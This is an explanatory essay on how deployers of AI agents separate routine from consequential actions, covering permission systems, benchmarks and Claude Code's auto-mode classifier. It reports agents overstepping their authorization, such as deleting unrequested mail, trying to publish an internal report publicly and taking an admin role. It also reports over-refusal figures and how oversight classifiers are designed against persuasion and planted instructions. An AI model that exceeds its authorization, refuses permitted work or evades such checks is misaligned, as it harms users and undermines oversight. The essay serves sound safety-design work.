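# Can deployers of AI agents separate routine tasks from consequential ones?

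## What "routine" and "consequential" mean when work is given to an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software tools with which it can read files, run commands, send messages or make payments. People give an agent work by describing what they want in ordinary language. Many organisations and individuals let the agent handle routine tasks alone and leave consequential decisions to a person. The question is whether they can maintain that division once the agent starts working.

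Sorting email is about as routine as office work gets, but an agent doing it can still take actions its user didn't ask for. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Emily, who asks her agent to look through her work email and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it also archives several threads and deletes a handful of messages. Emily checks at once and finds that the archived threads were low-priority and the deleted messages were promotions, so the agent did no damage. Emily is hypothetical, but in February 2026 an agent deleted mail from a real inbox after a similar request.

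A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as deleting one message. The deployer is whoever puts the agent to work and decides what it may do, which could be Emily or her employer. Authorization is what the user or deployer has permitted, in words or through settings, and it can be much narrower than what the agent can technically do. A permission system is the set of rules and checks that determine whether a tool call runs, gets blocked, or goes to a person or a second AI model for approval.

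*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Letting an agent do the routine part alone makes the user an approver, the fourth of the five levels. The agent plans and acts by itself, and returns to the user only when it gets stuck, needs a password, or needs approval for a consequential action. The paper lists how an agent could reliably identify consequential actions as an open problem at this level.

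### Two axes

"Routine" describes how someone does a piece of work and "consequential" describes its effects, so the two words are not opposites, though they sound like it in everyday speech.

An influential account from management theory treated routine and consequential as opposites. In 1960 Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, distinguished programmed decisions from nonprogrammed ones, and *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (Gorry and Morton, 1971) applied the distinction to computing. Simon described the two types as ends of a continuum. A decision is programmed to the extent that it is repetitive and the organisation has a definite procedure for it, so nobody has to think it through afresh. Nonprogrammed decisions, in Simon's words, are "novel, unstructured and consequential". "Consequential" fits poorly with the other two adjectives, because it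 depends on the effects of the decision rather than on what the decision-maker knows about the problem. Simon included it because some problems are important enough to deserve custom-made treatment. That is good advice, but a firm can still have a fixed procedure for an important decision.

Gorry and Morton's example of a fully structured problem is simple stock control. The system uses a rule to detect when supplies have fallen to the reorder point, calculates how much to buy with a formula, and chooses the order automatically. The order may be for a great deal of money even though no step needs judgment.

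Economists define "routine" more clearly. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) calls a task routine if machines can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules, regardless of how important the task is. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line meets this definition, but deciphering the handwriting on a personal cheque does not. Most adults find that a minor chore, but nobody understood the rules well enough to write them into a program.

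The 2003 definition is out of date in one respect, because AI models can now read handwriting even though no programmer wrote out the rules for it. Emily's inbox would count as nonroutine under that definition, since no explicit rules determine which messages she will want next month. Deployers of agents use "routine" more loosely, for a task they think follows known rules and needs no important judgment. They usually decide this from a description of the task, before the agent starts.

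Crossing the two axes gives four kinds of work:

| | Minor effects | Serious effects |
|---|---|---|
| **Routine** | Filing newsletters in a folder | Paying a supplier's invoice by bank transfer |
| **Not routine** | Suggesting a title for a slide deck | Deciding which job applicants to reject |

Paying an invoice by bank transfer is both routine and consequential. A clerk matches the invoice to the order, copies the account number and the amount, and presses send, perhaps forty times a week. Yet *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) gives direct financial transfers as its example of an action that nobody can reverse without outside help. A deployer therefore can't hand over everything routine and also keep back everything consequential. Keeping back the payments leaves people with some of the most repetitive work in the office, which they would most like an agent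 to take.

### Tests of consequence

A deployer can sort actions by their effects, asking whether anyone can undo the action, how bad the result would be if it went wrong, and how many people or systems it affects. Effects on outsiders and the sensitivity of the data also matter.

Zhang, Schoop and colleagues at Apple and the University of Washington examined such tests for actions on mobile phones. They held four workshops with 12 experts from one large technology company. The experts imagined a voice assistant acting for them while their hands and eyes were busy, and said which actions would need explicit confirmation. They then revised a draft list of effects, adding effects on other people.

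They also found its treatment of reversibility too simple. The draft sorted actions by whether a user could reverse them instantly, in several steps, or only with outside help. But how easily an action can be undone can depend on timing. Some messaging apps let the sender retract a message for only two minutes, and an order is easier to cancel just after it is placed than once it has shipped. Undoing an action can also leave something behind, such as a confirmation email in someone else's inbox. Other circumstances matter too. Logging into a bank account from a foreign country may set off security checks that the same login at home would not. Twelve people from a single company cannot settle what everyone should count as serious, but their list shows how much a simple label leaves out.

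*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically. Medium-risk actions go ahead while the operator gets a notice. Actions that are either high-risk or irreversible wait for explicit human approval.

That "or" matters because the two tests can give different results for the same action. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of 156 short scenarios about when agents should ask, includes one in which a user asks an agent to clear generated files out of the Downloads folder. The agent could reasonably put a thumbnail in the Trash, since the user then has 30 days to get it back. Permanently deleting the same thumbnail fails the reversibility test, so under the AWS scheme the agent must wait for a person. But the deletion is low in severity,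 because a thumbnail is a small preview image that software can usually make again. The opposite conflict occurs when an agent shares a folder of salaries with the whole company. The user can stop sharing the folder with one click, but colleagues will still know what they have read.

People do not agree on the answers either. Three computer-science students labelled each of Pochampally's scenarios according to whether the agent should act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. They were unanimous on 79 of the 156, split two to one on 70, and reached no majority on the other seven. On the simpler question of whether the agent should act at all, their agreement was 0.543, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The panel was small, and Pochampally treats its labels as an informed reference point rather than the truth. Still, if a deployer tells an agent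 to "check with me before anything important", sensible people would apply that instruction differently.

### Permission is a separate question

None of these tests explains what went wrong in Emily's inbox, where the effects were slight but the agent had gone beyond its authorization. Zhang, Li and colleagues give an even smaller case, in which an agent adds a reaction to its user's own pull request (a proposed change to shared code) without permission. An agent can also cause serious harm while staying within its authorization, as when a user tells it to erase the only copy of a project, means it, and regrets it the next day.

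An agent can also complete its task correctly but overreach along the way. In another of their examples, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. It would pass a test that checked only whether it had solved the problem.

Conventional software avoids much of this by fixing permissions in advance, such as which roles can open which files. Agents receive much of their authority through instructions in ordinary language, which can leave unclear what they are allowed to do. Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that when an agent exceeds its authority, it damages the user's trust and sense of control whether or not harm follows, and that the user may have to answer for what the agent did.

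Pochampally's annotators were more forgiving. They judged 12 pairs of scenarios that differed only in what the user had requested. In one pair, the agent proposes moving a meeting after the user asks it either to move the meeting or only to report calendar conflicts. Votes for letting the agent act fell from 80.6% to 52.8% when the request didn't cover the action, but a majority still wanted the agent to go ahead in 8 of the 12 unrequested cases. Some actions that one user considers overreach will seem like initiative to another, so a deployer cannot tell from an instruction's wording alone how far the agent may go.

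### Where the line runs

Deployers can draw the line between whole tasks, between tools, or between single actions. A line between tasks is the easiest to state. For example, an agent may be allowed to tidy folders but not to touch payroll. A line between tools, or between types of operation, is finer. In a baseline for its customers, AWS lets read-only operations proceed without review, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes, and requires stricter approval for financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders. The finest line depends on the details of each call. The system in *Beyond OAuth* (2026) is meant to permit only the operations that a user's task implies, down to the account number and amount of a bank transfer. It opens a dialog with the user when a call deviates.

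A rule that permits an agent to clean up the Downloads folder covers both moving files to the Trash and deleting them permanently. A rule about tools can't separate the two either, because in Pochampally's scenario both actions use the same file-removal tool and differ in one setting. Only a rule that takes account of that setting can allow one and block the other.

Separating tasks more finely takes more work, because a person or a system has to judge every tool call. It can also miss cumulative effects. Archiving one email thread is trivial, but archiving five thousand in a row may not be, even though the last call looks exactly like the first.

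### What it would mean for the line to hold

At every level, a permission system can make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of actions needing to be stopped that the system allows. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks or delays. Neither rate means much alone, because a system that approves everything has no false alarms and one that blocks everything has no misses.

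The effect of the two rates also depends on how rare serious actions are. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls, of which 10 should go to a person, and its permission system has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The system fails to send one serious action to the person. The person receives nine requests that matter and about 50 that do not, and has to stay alert through all of them.

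Some tests of agents don't count both errors. Serdar and Mertayak (2026) point out that one earlier benchmark gives a zero both to an agent that declined authorized work and to one that crashed. Their benchmark, *SteerBench-Work*, has 106 scenarios, and the correct response in 56 of them is to proceed, so it can measure how often a model wrongly holds work back.

*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) separates how risky a task looks from whether the agent is allowed to do it. It turns each workflow into four versions: ordinary permitted work, permitted work that looks risky, forbidden work that looks routine, and openly harmful work. Here the agent itself decides whether to go ahead, but it can make the same two errors, misses and false alarms. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 acted safely in 99.9% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine, so it missed very few. It completed only 40.4%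 of the permitted tasks that looked risky. Its false alarm rate on those tasks was at most 59.6%, since some of the incomplete tasks may have been ordinary failures to do the job.

The same model looks much less cautious in Pochampally's scenarios. It chose to act in 40.3% of the cases where most annotators would have held back, and held back in 20.9% of those where most would have acted. The most likely reason is that the two tests use different criteria for when an agent should stop. Yang and colleagues created forbidden tasks by disguising harmful requests, while Pochampally's scenarios mostly concern benign actions that a user might want to hear about first. Deployers separating routine from consequential work mostly face cases like Pochampally's, and a model's near-perfect record against disguised harm is little evidence of how well it will handle them.

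An agent's error rate also has to stay low over time. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. The developer would have to renew the certificate if changes to the agent's specifications or surroundings invalidated it. A new tool that can alter a database, for instance, could require approvals that the original test didn't cover. In one form of scope creep, a user who started by asking for suggestions may come to let the agent archive mail, and later delete it, without ever deciding to treat those tasks as routine.

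Deployers can separate routine tasks from consequential ones if both error rates, judged by the deployer's own standard of what should reach a person, stay low as models, tools and habits change. How low they need to be depends on the work: hardly anyone will notice if an agent misfiles one newsletter in a hundred, but one wrong bank transfer in a hundred could cost more than the agent saves.

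## Why the name of a task does not fix what its steps will do

A deployer cannot tell from a task's name what each of its steps will do, so keeping both error rates low takes more than sorting the tasks once, handing over the routine ones and keeping the rest. Five mechanisms can each produce a consequential action in the middle of a task that everyone reasonably thought was routine, even when the agent is competent and nobody is attacking it.

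### The same upload in two places

Programmers store a project's files in a repository and "push" new code to it many times a week. An agent that pushes code to its team's private repository is doing routine work, but if it uses the same command to push the same files to a public repository, it leaks them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives this example while explaining a change to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code can send its proposed actions to a second AI model, which allows or blocks them in place of a person. That model now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before a push runs.

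What a command does depends on when it is run as well as where. One common command discards any changes that a programmer has not yet committed to the project's history. If there are none, the command does no harm, but the same command run an hour later could delete an hour's work. Anthropic therefore gives the reviewer the current state of the repository before the reviewer rules on the command.

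Destructive actions are harder to recognise in business software. *Your agent's permission model stops at your home folder* (2026), a post by WorkOS, which sells access controls for agents, compares the command for erasing a folder, which programmers recognise on sight, with a request to archive a batch of deals in a sales database, which looks like any other request. Whether the archiving is routine or disastrous depends on which deals the ID numbers in the request refer to and whether those deals are still open.

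A permission system can look up such facts if somebody has recorded them and included them in the check. Software can tell almost instantly whether a repository is public, but it is harder for it to detect that a client list became sensitive on Monday because the firm had started merger talks.

### Choices the instruction leaves open

In sales software, an "opportunity" is a possible sale that the firm is tracking. A WorkOS post describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to clean up the stale opportunities. The agent closes 214 of them without a word, and 12 turn out to have been active. The numbers are illustrative, and WorkOS sells a product to people worried about such mistakes, but the instruction does leave unclear how long a deal must sit untouched before it is stale and whether the user means their own deals or the whole team's. "Clean up" could also mean either closing the deals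 or listing them for someone to review.

Even if each of those questions had only two sensible answers, the instruction could mean eight different jobs. The mildest is to list the user's own deals that nobody has touched for a year, and the most drastic is to close every deal in the company that has been untouched for a month. A deployer who marked "pipeline clean-up" as routine was probably thinking of something near the first.

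The agent could ask. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points to older research on how people and machines share control, which produced explicit rules for when a machine should act, ask or hand control back. Some of these rules weigh the downside of asking against the value of the missing information. For today's agents, the paper argues, they would also have to allow for uncertainty about what a tool will do, whether the user can reverse it, what the agent may do and whether a person is available to answer.

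Such a rule only helps if the agent detects that it has a choice to make. An agent that takes "stale" to mean "untouched for 30 days" and carries on never considers asking. But if the agent asks about every ambiguous word, the user might as well clean up the pipeline alone.

### An obstacle can change the task

Inside Anthropic, an agent tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated reviewer blocked the attempt and prompted the user for next steps. The agent was still trying to put the report somewhere people could read it, but the new step would have made it public, which the person who gave the instruction had no reason to consider at the time.

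Office and software work is full of small obstacles, such as a missing program, an expired password or a file that someone else has open. Much of an agent's value comes from getting past them without help. But workarounds are the part of the task that the deployer is least likely to have considered, because the agent needs one only after the expected method has failed.

*When One Task Becomes Another* (Soto, 2026) describes agents that keep a legitimate goal but generate workarounds that exceed the authority they received for the original task. Soto separates task-lineage failures from scope-identification failures and argues that they need different controls. On the plainest reading, task lineage is about how one task grows out of another, and scope identification is about what the original permission covered. The attempt to publish the report would then be a failure of task lineage, since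 a permitted upload led to a publication that nobody had permitted.

Another incident at Anthropic looks more like a failure of scope identification. An agent was asked to set up read-only access to billing information, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, though no obstacle had led it to do so. A check could catch this mismatch by comparing the request with the role, without knowing the agent's earlier steps, and the automated reviewer did catch it. To catch the publication, a check also has to establish that saving a file internally doesn't cover putting it on a public site when the internal drive is down.

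Soto's safeguard is to require fresh authorization whenever the task materially changes. The surrounding system gives or refuses it, so the decision isn't left to an agent that is trying to finish the task. Deciding which changes are material is hard. If the agent reports them, the deployer is relying on the same judgment that produced the workaround. If the system treats every detour as material, the user gets a permission prompt whenever a program is missing. The system could look for signs such as a new destination, a new account or a new group of people affected, but it would miss changes its designers hadn't listed.

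### Four hundred refunds of $40

Suppose a shop lets its agent issue refunds of up to $50 without approval and sends anything larger to a manager. A courier loses a day's parcels, and the agent refunds 400 customers $40 each. The permission system checks each refund separately against the $50 limit, so it allows all of them. The shop pays out $16,000 without the manager being asked to approve any of it.

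The obvious fix is to limit the total. With a cap of $1,000 a day, the agent can issue 25 refunds of $40 before the next one goes to the manager. But the system has to keep a running total, and somebody has to choose the period it covers. Under a daily cap, the agent could still issue the same 400 refunds over 16 days without involving the manager, and two agents with separate totals could do it in eight.

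Lowering the limit on a single refund to $30 sends all 400 requests to the manager, who will probably stop reading the near-identical messages properly well before the end. The manager needs a single question about the whole batch, with the total on it. To produce that question, the agent or the permission system has to treat the refunds as one decision before the money is sent.

WorkOS recommends a fixed rule that no agent may issue a refund above a set amount without a human involved. The rule is a sensible guard against one very large refund, but it would allow all 400 small ones.

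Besides spending the shop's money, the agent has in effect set its policy on lost parcels by paying $40 to everyone who complained. Customers whose parcels disappear next month may expect the same amount, although nobody at the shop chose that policy.

### Permission that outlasts its purpose

Suppose a user connects an agent to a calendar so that it can book one meeting. The connection typically gives the agent a token, a digital key that lets software use an account without the password. According to WorkOS, these tokens tend to cover everything the service can do, and the user grants them only once, when connecting the service. If the user asks for a summary of the week a month later, the agent still has a token that would let it cancel every appointment that week.

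Organisations do the same thing on a larger scale. AWS warns customers that agents accumulate broad, overlapping responsibilities over time. Teams also write permissions with wildcards (entries that match everything of a given type), or grant whatever makes the first deployment convenient. The agent can then do more damage than it could with only the permissions its job requires.

Circumstances can change while an agent's permission stays the same. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* treats this as a form of a known security flaw, in which a system checks something and relies on the result later. Authority that was valid when issued may no longer be valid when the agent acts. People generally stop if they lose their authority halfway through a job, but an agent with no way to refer the matter to someone carries on.

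What the user approved can also change afterwards. WorkOS describes a flaw in Cursor, a coding tool, that researchers disclosed in August 2025. Once someone had approved a harmless configuration for connecting Cursor to an outside tool, an attacker could replace the command behind it, and Cursor did not ask the user for approval again. That same month, attackers used stolen tokens from an AI chat agent's connection to Salesforce, a sales database, to export data from more than 700 organisations. The attackers needed only the access the agent had kept, so the agent did not have to do anything wrong.

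### Discretion in front-line work

Managers faced much of this long before software could follow instructions in ordinary language. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. Legislators and senior officials set the policy, but Lipsky argued that these workers make much of it in practice, because they have wide discretion over individual cases and their separate decisions "become, or add up to, agency policy". In the same way, separate decisions about refunds add up to the shop's refund policy.

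Lipsky doubted that more detailed rules necessarily leave workers less discretion. Most welfare departments had encyclopedic regulations that changed constantly, so nobody could expect staff to follow more than the basic ones. Police officers saw far more infractions in a day than they could make arrests for. Workers who have more rules than they can apply use discretion in choosing among them. The same could happen to an agent whose deployer adds another paragraph to its instructions after every mistake.

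A category can keep its name while people use it for different work. Lipsky describes an example from American veterans' hospitals, which could treat outpatients only if they needed tests or other care before an expected admission. Few of the patients in this pre-admission category ever entered the hospital. Doctors had apparently been using it to treat people who needed care but not a bed. When the Veterans Administration began to allow outpatient treatment, one hospital's new programme took 148 patients in its first five months. Over the same period, the number in the pre-admission category fell from 122 to 73, and 51 patients transferred directly from it to the new programme.

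The comparison with agents is limited because Lipsky's workers had interests of their own, such as manageable caseloads and freedom from supervision, and sometimes resisted their managers on purpose. None of the five mechanisms depends on an agent having such interests. Lipsky's argument about the work itself does carry over to agents. Some situations are too complicated to reduce to a programmed format, and some call for a response to the particular person or case. Lipsky also conceded that some front-line tasks, such as traffic duty or handling gun-permit applications, involve little discretion. So the name of a task can be a fairly good guide to some kinds of work but a poor guide to others.

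### Why longer instructions do not close the gap

A deployer will naturally respond by writing more detailed instructions that specify which deals are meant, how old they are, whose they are, and what to do when the drive is unavailable. Economists have a theory of why such instructions cannot cover every case. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) defines a complete contract as one that covers everything that can ever happen. Real contracts are often ambiguous and omit important things.

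In Hart's example, a power plant is built next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for its coal. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and it is hard to specify in advance what "pure" means. Ten years later, the impurity that matters turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to produce and more expensive for the plant to burn, and the contract may allow the mine to supply it.

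Hart and the economist Sanford Grossman concluded that the critical question about an incomplete contract is who has the right to decide what it leaves out. They called this right the residual control right and identified it with ownership. If the contract doesn't specify what kind of coal to dig, the mine's owner decides. An agent owns nothing, but when it runs alone, it makes the choices its instructions omit unless a check stops it and passes the choice to a person. Longer instructions reduce the number of these choices but don't change who makes the rest.

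Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied the theory of incomplete contracts to AI. They focused mainly on reward functions, the scores that a system learns to maximise in training, but their reasons for incompleteness also apply to written instructions. People can't foresee every circumstance, and working out what to say about the ones they do foresee takes effort. Naming every file worth keeping in a folder, for example, could take a user longer than emptying it by hand. Some terms also cost too much to enforce, or depend on facts that nobody can observe or describe without ambiguity. A colleague would understand "Don't send anything the client would find embarrassing", but no permission system can look up what would embarrass the client.

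An agreement that looks complete can still leave some situations out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a buyer who promises $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. The deal doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or a delivery of rotten peas.

Extra clauses can also do harm. In *More Is Less*, Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2024) ask why people leave events out of contracts even when they can easily foresee and describe them. A clause covering an event gives the parties less to argue about if that event happens, but the agreed outcome also becomes a reference point if something else happens, which can make it harder for them to settle. In Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart's model, the contract without the clause is better when the parties agree on what a reasonable split of the gains would be.

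That theory is about people bargaining with each other, so it does not apply directly to an agent and its user, but a related problem seems plausible. If a user lists ten files that the agent must never delete, the agent may take the list as complete and assume it can delete any other file.

### The case for drawing the line anyway

These arguments show how the name of a task can mislead a deployer, but not how often it does. Anthropic thinks that most permission prompts in Claude Code are probably for safe, routine commands. If that is typical, an agent can misread the context or fill a gap badly many times before it matters. Most gaps also have several acceptable answers. If an agent puts a newsletter in "Reading" when its user would have chosen "News", little harm is done. This is a good reply to worries about context and open choices in low-stakes work, but it doesn't apply to the refunds,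 where individually harmless steps add up to a problem.

A rough sorting of tasks can also be useful even if it is wrong about some steps, because it directs human attention. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. People may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, not because they spotted a danger. Still, the difference suggests that they engage more with a proposal for a whole piece of work than with a stream of single commands.

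Reviewing a plan is a good way to catch choices that the instruction left open. "Close 214 deals belonging to the whole team" and "issue 400 refunds, total $16,000" are hard to miss when the user sees them before the agent acts. A plan also solves the problem of small steps adding up, so long as it includes the total. It helps much less with obstacles, because the agent meets those after the user has approved the plan.

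Deployers can also specify narrow tasks tightly. "Refund $40 to the card used for this order, once" leaves an agent almost nothing to decide. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Position: AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, argue that existing web protocols for proving identity and granting access can be extended to agents, with ordinary language as one way to set the controls. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, recommends in *The Agent Access Model* granting access for the current task and "ideally not one second longer". Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, proposes that security teams keep a table of their workflows, listing for each the agent's level of autonomy, the person responsible for it and the date the grant expires.

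Expiry dates and single-task access directly address permission that outlasts its purpose. Precise wording settles most of the choices a task leaves open. Limits on what an agent may access also help with obstacles, and the deployer can set them without predicting the obstacle. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* suggests letting users constrain an agent's resources, tools and scope without specifying every action, as operators already do when planning drone flights. An agent without access to any public site cannot publish the report there, whatever went wrong with the internal drive.

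Tight specification makes the agent get stuck more often. Relying on it is also awkward, because ordinary software could already do the tasks that people can specify completely. Refunding $40 to a known card, for example, doesn't require an AI model. Deployers turn to agents largely for work like Emily's inbox, where they would struggle to write out the rules.

The strongest evidence that deployers can separate routine tasks from consequential ones is that human organisations delegate in this way all the time. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot whose designers reward it only for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human mover whose contract also mentions only the boxes walks around the vase, because law and custom supply the missing terms, and because people who break things can lose money, work or their reputation. Agency law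 similarly recognises implied authority, the unstated powers that go with a job. Firms rely on this when they give new employees vague instructions, and they accept the losses.

Today's agents are better placed than that robot because their models have learned from enormous amounts of human writing. Most would probably steer around the vase, though experiments are needed to show how often they respect unstated limits. To the extent that they do, this reply covers context, open choices and obstacles. It will not cover them perfectly, because the right action depends on the situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that nobody cares about the vase if the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients.

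The comparison with employees is weaker for small steps that add up and for permission that stays in place. An agent has no wages or reputation to lose. It also works so fast that colleagues have little time to notice a mistake, although they would have somewhat longer if its actions were easier to undo. An agent could issue 400 refunds during the manager's lunch break, whereas a clerk would need days and would very likely mention the lost parcels to the manager on the first afternoon.

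## How permission systems sort actions

Because agents work so fast, deployers usually put software between an agent's decisions and their effects. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, divides the controls into four layers: instructions, permission rules, sandboxes, and isolation by the operating system. Instructions are only advisory, while each of the other layers can stop the agent. Soldani considers confusion between the layers the most common cause of losing control. For example, if a user writes "never touch the payroll folder" in a project's instruction file, the agent may still be able to open the folder.

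### Limits on where an agent can act

A sandbox is a closed-off part of a computer where a program can run without reaching the rest. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in one by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system typically confines Codex to the current project, and network access is initially off. The user controls these limits on macOS, Linux and Windows, as Bolin (2026) explains in *Inside the Codex sandbox*.

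A sandbox sorts actions by where they happen. Codex, for example, can change files in the project without asking, but it needs permission for a harmless download. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) write that the requests held for approval are often mundane network calls or simple scripts. But a sandbox can catch a mistake like the attempt to publish the internal report without anyone having to foresee it.

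Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that sandboxes take upkeep, because someone has to configure each new capability, and that any task needing the network breaks the isolation. When OpenAI's own staff use Codex, it can reach expected domains, can't reach unwanted ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

### Rules, prompts and plans

Permission rules sort actions by what they look like. In Claude Code, an allow rule lets a matching command run, an ask rule sends it to the user, and a deny rule blocks it. The software compares the rule with the command as the agent wrote it, so a rule can miss a command that does the same thing but is worded differently. Anthropic warns that a rule for commands beginning "git push" doesn't match the same push if the agent puts an option between the two words.

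Broad allow rules fail more seriously. If a user allows every command that begins with "python", the agent can write and run any Python program. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends allowing a specific command instead, such as the one that runs a project's tests. Even a narrow rule can permit an option that its author didn't think of.

A deployer can avoid sorting actions in advance by sending almost all of them to a person for approval. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The person then sorts the actions one prompt at a time, and tends to read less carefully as the prompts pile up, a problem known as approval fatigue. This approach also requires someone to be present, so for unattended work Claude Code has a mode that refuses every action that would otherwise prompt for approval.

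Requiring approval only for listed actions reduces the number of prompts, but the list can omit consequential actions. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes an agent that investigates and repairs faults in Azure, the company's cloud service. In Review mode, the agent needs approval to restart a server or make other changes to Azure infrastructure, but not to send an email or post in a Teams chat, unless the deployer adds a separate rule. Without such a rule, the agent could email a customer false information about the fault, yet it would need approval for a restart that may cause a minute of downtime.

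Deployers also need to check the defaults. New agents start in Review mode, but incident response plans let the agent act alone by default. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, meaning faults in the live system, so an operator has to change the plan's setting to follow that advice. Microsoft also suggests watching the agent for two to four weeks and then letting it act alone wherever the operator always approves its proposals. That is sensible if the operator has been reading the proposals, but an operator who approves out of habit would produce the same record.

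Plan approval moves the decision to the start of the task. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, explores and writes a proposal, but it normally can't edit the project's source code until the user accepts. The user can accept and let the agent continue in auto mode, accept and review each edit, or send it back to keep planning. After acceptance, the chosen mode's checks apply to the steps that follow. The plan itself doesn't restrict the agent to the steps it lists.

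### Claude Code's auto mode

In auto mode, Claude Code leaves approval to an automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier. Anthropic tuned the classifier for overeager agents, which take more initiative than the user would approve, and for agents that misjudge how much an action will affect.

Most actions never reach the classifier, because auto mode handles them in three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run at once. So do commands that the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode suspends broad rules like the one for Python, which would hide the most dangerous commands from the classifier.
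2. Edits to most files inside the project also run without review. The user can inspect them afterwards through version control, software that keeps earlier versions of files.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most typed commands, web requests, and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

The classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it clears the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again, this time with instructions to reason carefully, and the second answer determines whether the action runs. This saves money because most actions pass the quick check. In Anthropic's tests, the slower check removed most of the false alarms but also let some dangerous actions through.

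The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose in case the agent persuades the classifier to approve an action, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. It also removes tool outputs, because an attacker may have planted instructions in a web page or file. When Anthropic put both back, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions users had plainly requested.

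Anthropic's default block rules fall into four groups:

- destroying data or sending it outside, such as mass deletion in cloud storage;
- weakening security, such as switching off logs;
- trusting something without good reason, such as running code from an outside repository;
- bypassing review or affecting other people, such as changing a shared resource.

At first, the classifier trusts only the project folder and the online repositories connected to that folder when the session began. It treats everywhere else as "outside," though users or administrators can add more trusted locations.

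A user can override most of these rules by describing the exact action. For example, Anthropic says that "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites a shared project's history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. Users can't override a hard denial this way. The built-in hard denial covers sending data to untrusted destinations, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies that want to forbid an action outright need a hard denial or an ordinary deny rule, because a developer's personal exception can override a softer company rule.

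Users can also add restrictions in conversation. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployments until the user lifts the restriction. The classifier rereads that sentence in the conversation at each check, because Claude Code doesn't store it as a rule. Anthropic warns that the restriction can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation to save space.

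Agents can delegate work to other agents, which creates another gap. The second agent receives its task where a user's message would normally be, so everything in the task looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user wrote, and checks again when the second agent returns its work.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and is told to find a safer way without working around the block. The user gets a notification and can approve a retry, but the agent carries on in the meantime. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. If nobody is there to answer prompts, Anthropic originally ended the run at that point, but now the agent keeps working and the blocked action doesn't run.

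### "Cancel my job"

In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, a user on a shared computing cluster told an agent, "cancel my job". The agent listed the jobs, chose the one with the closest matching name, and tried to delete it. Anthropic gives this as an example of what auto mode should block, and the documented order of checks indicates how it would do so.

Listing the jobs changes nothing, so the classifier should allow that step. If no permission rule covers the deletion, the classifier receives the user's three words and a command to delete, say, job 4821. The default rules protect shared jobs that the agent didn't create, so the quick check should flag the command. The slower check then has to decide whether the user authorised it. The user asked for a cancellation but never named job 4821. The agent inferred which job to delete, and that job might belong to a colleague, so the classifier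 blocks the deletion.

The agent can now ask which job the user meant. A reply such as "cancel job 4821" specifies both the action and its target, which is normally enough to clear the block. If the agent had started job 4821 itself earlier in the session, a default exception would have allowed the deletion, and the agent would not have needed to ask.

The block is right if the job belongs to somebody else, but it is a false alarm if the user has only one job on the cluster. The classifier can't distinguish these cases because it never received the list of jobs. Anthropic accepts such false alarms in exchange for protection against planted instructions.

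### A default that keeps moving

Auto mode began as a research preview on one of Anthropic's business plans. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026. On October 22 it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. By late November auto mode was the built-in default for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan, except for organisations using Anthropic's health-data configuration.

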